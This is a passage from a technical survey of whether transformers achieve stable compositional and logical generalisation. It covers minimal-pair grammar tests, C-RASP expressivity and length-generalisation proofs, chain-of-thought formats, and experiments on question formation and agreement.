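# Whether built-in structure or structure-focused pretraining can give transformers stable compositional and logical generalisation

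## The question and its terms

The transformer, a neural-network design introduced in 2017, underlies almost all of today's large language models. Transformers produce fluent, grammatical text, but a transformer that has learned a rule of grammar or logic may misapply it to sentences that are longer or more deeply nested than those in its training data, or structured differently. Results also vary between training runs, so one network may learn a rule while another with the same design and training data does not.

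Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", but in 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that there is no reason to expect a neural network that can handle one sentence to handle the other. Some researchers have since tried to supply the missing structure by redesigning the network or choosing its training data. Others expect larger models and more text to make this unnecessary. Researchers still dispute how much each approach helps and whether the gains last.

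### How a transformer learns

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The network revises these vectors in a series of layers. Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Frege to chatGPT* that every position computes three vectors: a query (roughly, what information this position needs), a key (what it has to offer) and a value (the content it passes on). At a verb, the query might seek a direct object, and the key at "John" might mark that word as a candidate. The better the match, the larger the share of John's value that flows to the verb. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of each query or key vector,

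Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where softmax turns each row of match scores into weights that add up to one. Nobody specifies what the queries and keys should encode. Training settles that, so a standard transformer starts with no grammar built in.

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token a little more probable. Pretraining is this process carried out on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further, usually shorter, training on data for a particular task. The weights start out random and the examples arrive in shuffled order. A number called the seed commonly fixes both, so researchers can repeat a run exactly or change the seed to see how much the result depends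 on chance.

A standard transformer runs through its layers once to produce each token, so the number of layers limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence. Chain of thought loosens this limit by having the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, with each written token becoming input for the next pass. The model may therefore solve problems this way that it fails when it has to answer immediately.

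### Inductive bias

Suppose a network learns to turn statements into questions from examples like "The nurse can see the boys who can swim", which becomes "Can the nurse see the boys who can swim?" It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, since both rules give the same question here. For "The nurse who can't swim can drive", however, the first rule gives the ungrammatical "Can't the nurse who swim can drive?", while the second gives the correct "Can the nurse who can't swim drive?" If every training example resembles the first sentence, nothing in the data favours the correct rule.

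Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. It can come from the network's design or from earlier training, as Wilson and Frank (2023) point out in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*. To find out which rule a network has learned, researchers use an out-of-distribution test, whose items differ systematically from the training data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used such a test in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, with questions like those above. A network that follows the main-clause rule scores 100% on the test and one that follows the first-auxiliary rule scores 0%, although both score 100% on new sentences like those in training.

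Such a test can mislead if the experimenter overlooks a third rule. Wilson and Frank trained networks on four strings of nine letters, such as "aaaabaaaa", for which the right output is "b". That letter is the middle, the fifth and the rarest. An earlier study had concluded that transformers prefer the middle letter, a stand-in for nested structure, but its test strings could not separate "middle" from "rarest". On strings that could, 79 of 100 transformers always chose the rarest letter, and none consistently followed either of the other rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a similar ambiguity in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* Their networks could classify strings of brackets by checking either that the brackets nest properly or merely that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The string ")(" passes only the second check.

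### Kinds of generalisation

Imagine a learner that has to work out who did what, and whose training data contain these four sentences:

- The otter slept.
- The nurse saw the boy.
- The nurse saw the boy on the bridge.
- Ann said that Tom knew that the boy slept.

"The nurse saw the otter" calls for lexical generalisation when the word and the sentence pattern are familiar but "otter" appeared only as a subject in training. "The boy on the bridge slept" calls for structural generalisation when phrases like "on the bridge" followed only objects in training. A learner that pairs each verb with the nearest noun will wrongly treat "bridge" as the subject of "slept". Depth generalisation means applying a rule more times, or nesting it more deeply, than in training, as in "Ann said that Tom knew that Eve thought that the boy slept".

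Kim and Linzen (2020) distinguish lexical from structural cases in *COGS*, a test that maps English sentences to logical formulas, and count depth among the structural cases. Lexical generalisation is easier because a learner can keep a whole sentence frame and swap one word, which *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) calls "smart template filling". In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) instead revive Robert Hadley's 1994 scale. Its top grade, strong systematicity, requires a learner to handle words in positions they never occupied in training, in embedded clauses as well as simple ones. The otter sentence already ranks near the top of that scale. A paper that reports "systematic" behaviour may therefore have tested only noun swaps.

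Logical generalisation means drawing valid inferences whatever the wording, content or number of steps. For example, from the premises "if the gate is open, the alarm is on", "if the alarm is on, the guard is not asleep" and "the gate is open", a model should conclude in two steps that the guard is not asleep. A model that only links words that occur together (gate, alarm, guard, asleep) can easily drop the "not" in the second step.

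### Stable accuracy

A model that gets the guard right once may have learned very little. Stable accuracy is accuracy that also holds under four kinds of change:

- **Seed.** Another training run, with different initial weights and a different order of examples, gives the same result.
- **Wording.** The answer stays the same if the second premise becomes "the guard sleeps only when the alarm is off".
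- **Content.** The model accepts a valid inference even when the conclusion is false. From "all whales are fish" and "no fish breathes air" it follows that no whale breathes air.
- **Depth.** Six linked premises work as well as two.

Averages hide failures of this kind. If four runs of the same experiment score 95%, 95%, 95% and 15%, the average is 75%, which describes none of them. When three-quarters of runs succeed, a researcher who tries only three seeds has a 42% chance of seeing no failures.

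Real runs cluster like this. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 networks per setting on the question-forming task. Scores on the out-of-distribution test clustered around 70% for three-layer networks, while most six-layer networks reached 100% and some fell to 0%. The six-layer networks applied a rule consistently, but which rule depended on the seed. In arithmetic, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) also report in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that some runs add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, but results vary widely between seeds.

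### Scoring grammar with minimal pairs

Much of the evidence on grammar comes from minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in whether they obey one grammatical rule. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the standard English collection, contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Without further training or any questions, a model earns a point for each pair in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token, calculated in practice by adding their logarithms.

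Guessing scores 50%, and a model that knows only sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%. The mean across the studies reviewed in *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) is 72%. Individual human raters agreed with the official answers 88.6% of the time, and a majority of raters did so for 96.4% of the pairs.

Why compare two sentences, when one could simply look for a probability below which sentences are ungrammatical? Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) answer this in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* with a small model of how text arises. A speaker has a message m and either realises it correctly or makes an error, which the variable g records. The probability of a sentence s is then

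P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m),

summed over all messages and both values of g. A rare message can outweigh good grammar. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom talk about several moons. Critics treat the lack of a universal cut-off as a sign that language models do not grasp grammaticality. On this account, though, even a model with perfect grammar would lack one. A good minimal pair holds the message fixed, so that the remaining difference reflects the error.

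The two sentences may also differ in length or in how common their words are, and adding up log probabilities penalises the longer sentence. For their Romanian collection *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) therefore use a corrected score called the syntactic log-odds ratio. They take the model's log probability for the sentence, subtract the log probability its words would have based on their individual frequencies alone, and divide the result by the number of tokens. Such corrections can change results, so scores from papers with different methods are not strictly comparable. The effect on the original BLiMP is modest, since most of its pairs match in length.

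Other reasons for caution are more serious. Templates generate the sentences, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for little structural variety and implausible meanings. Implausibility should affect both sentences in a pair about equally, so the lack of variety is the bigger problem. Models can also succeed by recognising familiar word sequences instead of using grammar. In *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual test of words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context, the best predictor of success for 14 models was whether simple word-sequence statistics could solve the pair.

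An average BLiMP score can hide failures on particular constructions. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) report an average of 84.2% for Llama-3 70B, a large model from Meta. It scored only 49.9%, about what guessing would give, on a set testing questions that wrongly move a word out of a clause serving as subject. Smaller models can be consistently wrong. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), a network trained on 100 million words favoured the ungrammatical sentence in nearly a third of the sets.

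SyntaxGym, the other common test of English grammar, evaluates a critical point in the sentence instead of the whole sentence. It uses surprisal, S(w | C) = −log₂ p(w | C), which rises as word w becomes less probable after context C. A word with probability one in eight has a surprisal of three bits. In the simplest case, which *CausalGym* (2024) describes, "is" must be more probable than "are" after "author" and less probable after "authors". The model gets credit only if both conditions hold, so a model that always prefers plural verbs gets none.

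Most of the 34 test suites in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) have stricter pass criteria than BLiMP. One uses the sentence "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers stumble at "found" because they have taken "kicked" for the main verb. Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" removes the ambiguity, and so does writing "who was kicked". A model passes if each change makes "found" less surprising and if swapping the verb reduces the surprise less when "who was" is present. Chance is about 25% over all suites, so a score of 60% is considerably further above chance than it would be on BLiMP.

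### Remedies and reasons for failure

Attempts to improve generalisation fall into three families. The first changes the architecture, for instance by reusing layers, making the network track a sentence's parse tree, or building a neuro-symbolic system, in which fixed, hand-written rules combine a neural network's outputs. The second, structure-focused pretraining, keeps the architecture and trains the network on data chosen for their structure, such as balanced brackets, invented grammars or logic puzzles, before or alongside ordinary text. The third adds data or computation, for instance by broadening the training data, enlarging the model or lengthening its chains of thought. Because structural methods often add computation too, a fair experiment needs a compute-matched control, a comparison model that gets similar extra computation without the structure.

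Which remedy can work depends on why the model failed. The model may be unable to represent the rule, meaning that no setting of its weights would compute the right answer for every input. More training examples cannot fix this, and experiments alone can rarely establish that it is the problem. When Zhao and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition, the networks were perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer numbers, however wide the layer was. The networks may have been unable to represent the rule, but the results would look the same if a solution existed and training never found it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a proof or a set of weights that works.

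A network may also fail to learn the rule even though it can represent it. Qin and colleagues gave their networks question-forming examples that fitted both rules, and varied a second task in which the networks copied statements. When none of the copied statements had a clause inside the subject ("the nurse who can't swim…"), the networks failed to learn the main-clause rule on all 50 seeds. When all of them did, the same architecture strongly favoured that rule, which shows that it could represent the rule and that the earlier failures were due to the training data.

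Models learn some rules in only some training runs. When Qin and colleagues mixed the two kinds of statement, the runs that stabilised ended at either 100% or 0%, while others kept switching between the rules. A remedy has to raise the share of successful runs, and a better result from the best run is not evidence that this share has risen.

Finally, a model may need a great deal of data to learn a rule. Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a small GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of web text, and it scored 20.9% on a BLiMP set about where "ever" may appear in sentences with "only". With 10 billion tokens, it scored 57.8%. Replacing 1% of the smaller corpus with text that contained about 3,000 examples of the construction raised the score to 69.4%, whereas the same amount of unrelated artificial text left it at 17.0%. Adding targeted text helped on eight of the nine sets they tried. The ninth set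 tests which noun a word like "himself" may refer to when another noun stands closer. Its score stayed below 50% however much of the targeted text was added, and the experiment does not show whether that network needed more examples or a different design.

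## Proofs about what transformers can generalise

With the right weights, a transformer can tell whether a string contains an even number of a's, but transformers trained on short strings usually fail on longer ones. Early theoretical work was mostly about which rules transformers can represent. More recent proofs are about which rules they will generalise from short inputs to longer ones, assuming an ideal learner. Both kinds of proof use artificial languages, because they need rules without exceptions.

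### Brackets, parity and the flip-flop

A formal language is a set of strings that obey exact rules. In 1-Dyck, the strings consist of properly nested brackets of one type. k-Dyck has k types, and each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. Embedded clauses work in a similar way. In "The nurse who the boys like sings", a reader has to remember "nurse" until the inner clause ends and "sings" appears.

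k-Shuffle Dyck only requires each type of bracket to balance separately, so pairs may cross. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), who use such strings for pre-pretraining in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, compare them to Swiss German, where nouns and verbs can pair up in crossing order.

PARITY and the flip-flop language involve no nesting. A string of a's and b's belongs to PARITY if the number of a's is even. A string of a's, b's and e's belongs to the flip-flop language if its last letter other than e is b. The last column of the table shows whether C-RASP, a small programming language, can express each rule.

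| Language | Rule | In the language | Not in it | In C-RASP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | One type of bracket, properly nested | (()()) |)( | Yes |
| k-Dyck (k ≥ 2) | Several types, properly nested | ([]) | ([)] | No |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | Several types, each balanced separately | ([)] | ([) | Yes |
| PARITY | Even number of a's | abba | abb | No |
| Flip-flop | Last letter other than e is b | aabee | bbae | No |

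### Programs that count

Yang and Chiang (2024) introduced C-RASP in *Counting Like Transformers* and proved that a transformer can carry out any C-RASP program on strings of any length. A program computes values at each position from the symbols up to that point. It can check the current symbol, count the positions so far that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". Attention counts by spreading its weight evenly over all earlier positions. This produces an average, so the network represents counts as fractions, which are as easy to compare as whole numbers because they share a denominator.

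For 1-Dyck, the program keeps three counts at each position i:

- open(i), the number of opening brackets up to i
- closed(i), the number of closing brackets up to i
- violations(i), the number of positions j ≤ i where open(j) < closed(j)

It accepts the string if, at the last position, there are no violations and open equals closed. On "())(" it computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
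| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Open minus closed | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Violations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the program rejects it because the third bracket has no open bracket to close. For "(())", the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets runs 1, 2, 1, 0. It never drops below zero and ends at zero, so the program accepts the string.

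Counting violations means counting the results of other counts, so this program has depth two. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that C-RASP programs of depth k can express exactly what transformers with k layers can, if the transformers store numbers outside attention with fixed precision. Each additional layer lets these transformers express new rules. In experiments, program depth closely predicted how many layers trained transformers needed. Looped transformers, which reuse their layers, are one attempt to get more depth.

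### What counting cannot do

Suppose Alice sees the first half of a string and Bob the second, and Bob must decide whether the whole string obeys a rule. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any rule in C-RASP, Alice only has to send Bob a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the string's length. She essentially sends him a fixed number of counts.

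That is not enough for k-Dyck. If the first half consists of 100 opening brackets of two types, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and each needs a different second half to close it. Alice has to send 100 bits, whereas a count up to 100 fits into seven. Copying arbitrary strings is impossible in C-RASP for the same reason. C-RASP can handle k-Shuffle Dyck, because a program can run the 1-Dyck check once for each type of bracket. Yet the linguist Noam Chomsky's classic ranking of grammars puts k-Shuffle Dyck above k-Dyck in complexity, so it is a poor guide to what is difficult for transformers.

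The argument does not rule out PARITY, since Alice could tell Bob whether her half has an odd or even number of a's. C-RASP programs fail on PARITY for a different reason. When the string contains only a's, every count in a program either stops growing or eventually grows at a steady rate as the string gets longer. Any comparison between two counts therefore settles on one answer, and so does everything the program computes from such comparisons. The right answer for PARITY, however, changes with every new a. A program that can also check whether a position is odd or even can handle strings of only a's, but Huang and colleagues prove that it still fails once b's come between the a's.

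The flip-flop language is difficult because it requires finding the last relevant symbol. Counts show how often the lamp went on and off, but not which happened last. The first occurrence of a symbol is easy to find because the count of earlier occurrences is zero there.

A rule against switching on a lamp that is already on, or switching off one that is off, can remove this obstacle, because the number of "on" commands minus the number of "off" commands then gives the lamp's state. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to checking whether a sequence of actions reaches a goal. If every action changes everything it is supposed to change, C-RASP can express the check for plans of any length. Without that condition, some planning problems contain the flip-flop language, and C-RASP cannot express them.

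### A guarantee for an ideal learner

Huang and colleagues connect C-RASP to learning through an idealised procedure. For each length n, the learner sees the correct output for every input of length up to n/2. It considers all transformers with a context of n tokens that reproduce these outputs exactly and whose calculations don't change when the input shifts within the context. From these it picks a transformer Tₙ whose complexity R(Tₙ) is within 1/n of the lowest possible value. R is a sum that grows with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also penalises attention that depends only on the positions of two tokens, since a model could otherwise easily learn a spurious link between distant positions.

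The theorem states that if a C-RASP program expresses the rule, there is a length N₀ such that, for every n > N₀, Tₙ gives the right output on all inputs of length up to n. The learner then generalises to inputs up to twice as long as any it has seen.

The proof works by elimination. A C-RASP program has a fixed size, so if one solves the task, the learner never needs a solution much more complex than that program, however long the inputs. Only finitely many algorithms fit under that limit. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain. Tasks such as copying arbitrary strings or adding long numbers have no such limit, so the learner has to choose ever more complex networks as n grows. This does not strictly prove that it will fail at twice the training length.

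Transformers trained in the ordinary way match the theory's predictions surprisingly well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. Their tests included 17 regular languages from the benchmark in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020). A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory can recognise. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs, and failed on the four for which they proved that no such program exists. LSTMs, older networks that update a running memory one token at a time, do well across the benchmark, so the failures come from the transformer's design.

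*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives the first general procedure for deciding which regular languages C-RASP can express. The procedure always gives an answer, and it runs in time polynomial in the size of a table listing the different effects strings can have on the machine that recognises the language. It can separate languages that look almost identical, such as the strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", which C-RASP can express, and those built from "ab" and "aabb", which it can't. In the second language, one more a than b can mean that a block has just begun, so either letter may follow, or that "aabb" is about to end, so only b may follow, and no set of counts can always tell these cases apart.

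Yang and colleagues then trained transformers on 125 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. On languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths, and on the others it soon collapsed. However, they first chose the network size and learning rate that did best on the longest strings. Next, they tried up to 1,000 random starting points per language until five networks fitted the training lengths perfectly, and their main results show the best of the five. The sharp divide therefore shows what a thorough search can find, but little about how often a single run succeeds.

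The boundary may also be less sharp outside regular languages. C-RASP can only compare sums of counts, so it cannot check whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's. In *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), trained transformers still scored 94% to 97% on longer strings for this rule and similar ones with higher powers. These scores do not show that the networks learned the exact rule, because a good approximation could score as well if few test strings fall near the rule's threshold.

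### How much training is enough?

The theorem guarantees that N₀ exists but does not give its size. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the program, even for programs of depth two. With such an algorithm, one could check whether two programs accept the same strings by comparing them on all strings up to the calculated length. A C-RASP program can encode a polynomial equation so that it accepts some string if and only if the equation has a whole-number solution. Comparing it with a program that accepts nothing would then reveal whether a solution exists, and no algorithm can decide that for every equation.

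This result describes the worst case. There are only finitely many programs of any size, so some training length is enough for all of them, but that length grows faster than any computable function as the size increases. Individual rules can be much easier. The 1-Dyck program, for example, has depth two, and transformers learn 1-Dyck from short strings. If every number in the network has limited precision, including those inside attention, the sufficient length is only exponential in the size of the program, and some programs do need strings that long.

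Limiting training strings to exponential length still leaves doubly exponentially many of them. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduce this to exponentially many by writing repetitions in compressed form, so that a million a's become "a, 1,000,000 times". They prove that two different programs always disagree on some string whose compressed description has a length polynomial in the size of the programs. Training on the strings with descriptions this short is therefore enough.

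The result helps to explain why transformers fail to generalise on PARITY even when no string may contain more than 50 a's. With that limit, PARITY does have a C-RASP program, which lists the permitted counts 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. The list grows with the limit, so the bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially with the limit. Checking that a string has more than 50 a's requires only one stored number, which takes few digits to write, and transformers learn that rule almost perfectly. But the result gives only an upper bound, so it does not prove that PARITY needs so much data. It also covers only fully fixed-precision transformers and programs that do not nest their counts, which excludes even 1-Dyck.

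None of these learners resembles ordinary training, which uses only a sample of the possible strings. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) study a learner that draws random weights until a network fits all the training examples, instead of searching for the simplest network. For 1-Dyck, the number of examples it needs is at most proportional to the number of layers times the width of the network, divided by the acceptable error rate. The guarantee applies to new strings from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover strings longer than those in training.

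### What chain of thought adds

Without chain of thought (written intermediate steps), transformers can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve in parallel. With chain of thought and enough steps, some transformer can simulate any computer program. This result again concerns what a transformer can represent.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that the advantage disappears if the model must also extend its reasoning reliably to longer problems. With a fixed set of tokens and standard ways of marking positions, any chain of thought that C-RASP can express solves only problems in TC⁰. For problems outside TC⁰, the ideal learner cannot guarantee generalisation to every longer length, because simulating a computer involves two familiar obstacles: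 copying text that contains repetitions, and looking up the most recent value of each memory cell, which is the flip-flop problem.

A suitable format for the model's written steps can remove both obstacles. Signpost tokens give every memory cell its own label, so the model never has to find its place among identical symbols. The model also records changes ("0 became 1") instead of current values, so it can work out a cell's value by counting the changes in each direction, as with the lamp that nobody may switch on twice. Kraus and colleagues prove that, if the supply of signposts can grow with the problem, the ideal learner can learn to simulate any computer program, with a chain of thought that grows only in proportion to the program's running time and the length of its input.

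PARITY is in TC⁰ and needs no signposts, but the format still matters. To find whether "1101" has an even or odd number of 1s, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", starting with "even" for zero. It stops once it has written more words than there are 1s in the input, and the last word is the answer. At each step, the model only has to compare two counts and look at the previous word.

In experiments with small transformers trained on problems of length up to 30, this format worked for PARITY up to length 60, whereas an ordinary chain of thought failed. Signposts also helped the models evaluate logical formulas and track five objects as they changed places. On the tracking task, signposts let the models succeed at up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved the results further. These figures come from the three best of seven seeds, so they give little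 evidence of how often training succeeds. Kraus and colleagues also prompted three pretrained models, the largest being Llama-3.3 70B, to use numbers as signposts. This generally raised accuracy without further training, especially on longer problems.

### Does large-scale pretraining remove the limits?

Large language models might have learned ways around these limits, since they have far more layers than the networks in most of these experiments and have seen far more text. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tests this with copying and retrieval tasks. Retrieval here means finding the symbol next to a given one, such as the b to the right of the first 7 in "k 7 b 7 m", or the m to the right of the last 7. The theory predicts that transformers can generalise retrieval to longer strings when the symbol they look up occurs only once or when they need its first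 occurrence, but not when they need its last. It also predicts that they can copy longer strings only if no symbol repeats. In both tasks, direction should make no difference.

Veitsman and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models (8B and 70B) and two Qwen2.5 models (7B and 32B) on these tasks, with 1,500 strings at each of five lengths from 10 to 50. The results did not closely match the predictions. All four models were better at retrieving the symbol on the right than the one on the left, and better at copying forwards than backwards. They copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, although in theory this should not generalise, and did badly at retrieving the neighbour of a first occurrence, which in theory should be learnable. Pretraining had evidently strengthened some abilities but not others, probably because models get more practice at continuing a sequence than at reversing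 it when they train on ordinary text.

The models did make errors of the predicted kind on longer copying tasks. They copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly but made occasional mistakes in scrambled Latin filler text of about 500 tokens. Nearly all the mistakes began after a word that appeared more than once with different text after it. The meaning of an ordinary passage, which filler text lacks, may help a model keep its place.

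Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on strings of up to 100 symbols and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. It scored 100% on all six tasks that C-RASP can express and lower on all four that C-RASP cannot. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. Fine-tuning had strengthened the attention heads that look backwards, and when the researchers disabled these heads, the model could no longer copy in reverse.

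The preference for one direction therefore came from pretraining, and targeted training could correct it. The failures on the other four tasks persisted after both pretraining and fine-tuning, as the theory predicts. But this part of the evidence comes from a single model, small by current standards, and includes only training runs that fitted the training data completely, so it doesn't rule out that a much larger model would do better at the lengths people use.

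### Natural language and finite models

An impossibility proof about strings of unlimited length does not imply that a model will fail on any particular sentence. Every real model has a limited context, and people seldom nest clauses very deeply. Within a fixed length limit, C-RASP can express PARITY and every other rule, if necessary by listing cases. In practice, success depends on whether the model sees enough data to learn such a list or finds a better solution, and the existing bounds are too loose to determine this for a large language model.

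The positive results apply to transformers that mark each position with its own learned vector or do not mark positions at all. Many large language models instead use rotary encodings, which express the distance between tokens by rotating their query and key vectors. Experiments suggest that the same predictions hold for these models, but the guarantee does not yet cover them.

The largest gap concerns structural generalisation. The ideal learner of Huang and colleagues sees every input up to a certain length, so its training data include every short sentence structure. A child or a language model may never have met the structure of a sentence even as short as "The boy on the bridge slept". A theorem that assumes complete data on short inputs does not apply here, so testing how transformers handle unseen structures requires experiments that deliberately leave them out of the training data.

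## Unmodified transformers on controlled data

In the question-forming task, the training data has no questions formed from statements with a clause inside the subject, such as "The nurse who can't swim can drive". In 2020 it looked as if only networks with built-in parse trees would reliably move the main auxiliary to the front in such sentences. Ordinary transformers have since learned to move it correctly, though not in every training run.

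### Trees, then transformers

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and no transformers. They generated sentences from a small grammar with 75 words and trained the networks to copy each one or turn it into a question, depending on a marker at its end. In training, only copied sentences could have a clause inside the subject. The networks were then tested on turning such sentences into questions. Most garbled the end of the question, so McCoy and colleagues scored only its first word, which shows which auxiliary the network moved.

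They trained each design from 100 random starting points. The results depended on details with no obvious link to grammar, such as the type of attention, and one design's scores ranged from 17% to 90% across starting points. Success on questions also did not carry over to a second task, in which networks put sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb should agree with "zebra", but agreement with the nearest noun fits all the training examples equally well. One recurrent network had a median score of 78% on questions and 0% on tense.

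Only one design did well on both tasks, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on tense. It combined words into phrases and phrases into sentences along the parse tree, both when reading and when writing. It received the correct parse of every sentence, and its scores fell to 5% and 7% when the trees simply branched to the right. Giving a standard recurrent network the correct parse as brackets in the text helped little (35% and 0%). Doing well therefore required both the right trees and an architecture that used them. The same design learned the first-auxiliary rule perfectly when the training examples required it, so its structure did not force the result.

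McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may need built-in syntactic structure, at least for a learner that has only text. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) extended the test to transformers and found that they too favoured rules about word order.

Researchers may have stopped training those transformers too soon. They often end a run when accuracy stops improving on new sentences similar to the training data. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained their networks for 300,000 steps. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar questions rose from below 40% at the usual stopping point to somewhat under 90% by the end. On tense, it rose from below 50% to nearly 80%. Generalisation that appears only long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking.

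Depth also mattered. Murty and colleagues trained ten seeds at each depth from two to ten layers. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, while the shallowest and deepest networks seldom or never did. They counted a run as successful once its accuracy had crossed 80%, which is lenient because accuracy on this task can fall again.

### Predicting every word

The later transformers also had a different training objective. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, networks learned only to produce the question from the statement. Murty and colleagues trained language models, which must predict the statement as well. If the statement and its marker are tokens s₁ to sₘ and the question is tokens sₘ₊₁ to sₙ, a language model minimises

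−Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 1 to n,

while the older objective starts the sum at m + 1.

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five training objectives on five tasks: English questions, German questions, passives, tense and simple verb agreement. Only language modelling gave high scores on all five tasks, though its average over five seeds was about 75% on English questions and on tense. On every task, some seeds reached 100% and others did not.

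The next-best setup used the same kind of network and the same input, but counted only errors in the question. On English questions, its best average was 60%, with 12 layers, and three of its five seeds were perfect. Predicting the statement therefore helps a lot but isn't strictly necessary. Ahuja and colleagues also found that a recurrent network learned the main-clause rule for questions when trained as a language model, so part of what looked like an architectural limit in 2020 was due to the training objective.

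Why would predicting more words favour the more complicated rule? Ahuja and colleagues argue that the rule is only more complicated in isolation. A grammar that has to generate whole sentences can use one description of a noun phrase for subjects and objects alike, whereas a grammar without nesting needs a separate pattern for each case. They compared grammars for the agreement task using Bayes' rule,

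P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) P(G),

where P(D | G) measures how well grammar G fits the data D, and P(G) is higher for simpler grammars. Transformers generalised correctly where the nested grammar had the higher total score, and failed in a case where the flat grammar did. That fits the explanation, but it is a correlation over a handful of artificial datasets.

Language modelling does not help in every form. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) used real speech addressed to children and trained some networks on next-word prediction before they learned to form questions. This pretraining made transformers less likely to follow the main-clause rule, and results varied considerably with the pair of auxiliaries in the sentence. The objective was similar to that of Ahuja and colleagues, but it was used in a separate phase and on much less uniform text.

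### Two rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues also searched for smaller networks within a partly trained one by switching off some of its attention heads. After 15,000 steps, the whole network scored 30% on the unfamiliar questions. One selection of heads left a smaller network that scored 100% on them, while another left one that scored 0% but still answered every familiar question correctly. The network therefore contained both the correct rule and a rule that worked only on familiar questions. The same search found neither rule in networks with random weights, so the search had not created them. Both rules remained present for most of training, even as the whole network moved towards the correct one.

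They then added 10,000 examples that fit only the main-clause rule to the original 100,000. The network soon generalised perfectly, and no subset of its attention heads produced the first-auxiliary rule any more. Adding direct evidence in this way works when someone knows in advance which structure is missing.

Without direct evidence for either rule, the rest of the training data determines which one a model learns. Qin and colleagues had shown that when a model learns to form questions, also training it to copy statements with a clause inside the subject favours the main-clause rule. The results for tense are similar. When only 5% of the training sentences had a clause between subject and verb, models from most random seeds did no better than chance on the test sentences. When that share rose to 50%, most learned to find the true subject, including in sentences where a phrase like "by the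 yaks" came before the verb.

The variety of sentence structures has a separate effect. Qin and colleagues kept the number of copied statements at 50,000, all with a clause inside the subject, and changed only the number of distinct parse trees among them. They trained models from 50 random seeds for each setting.

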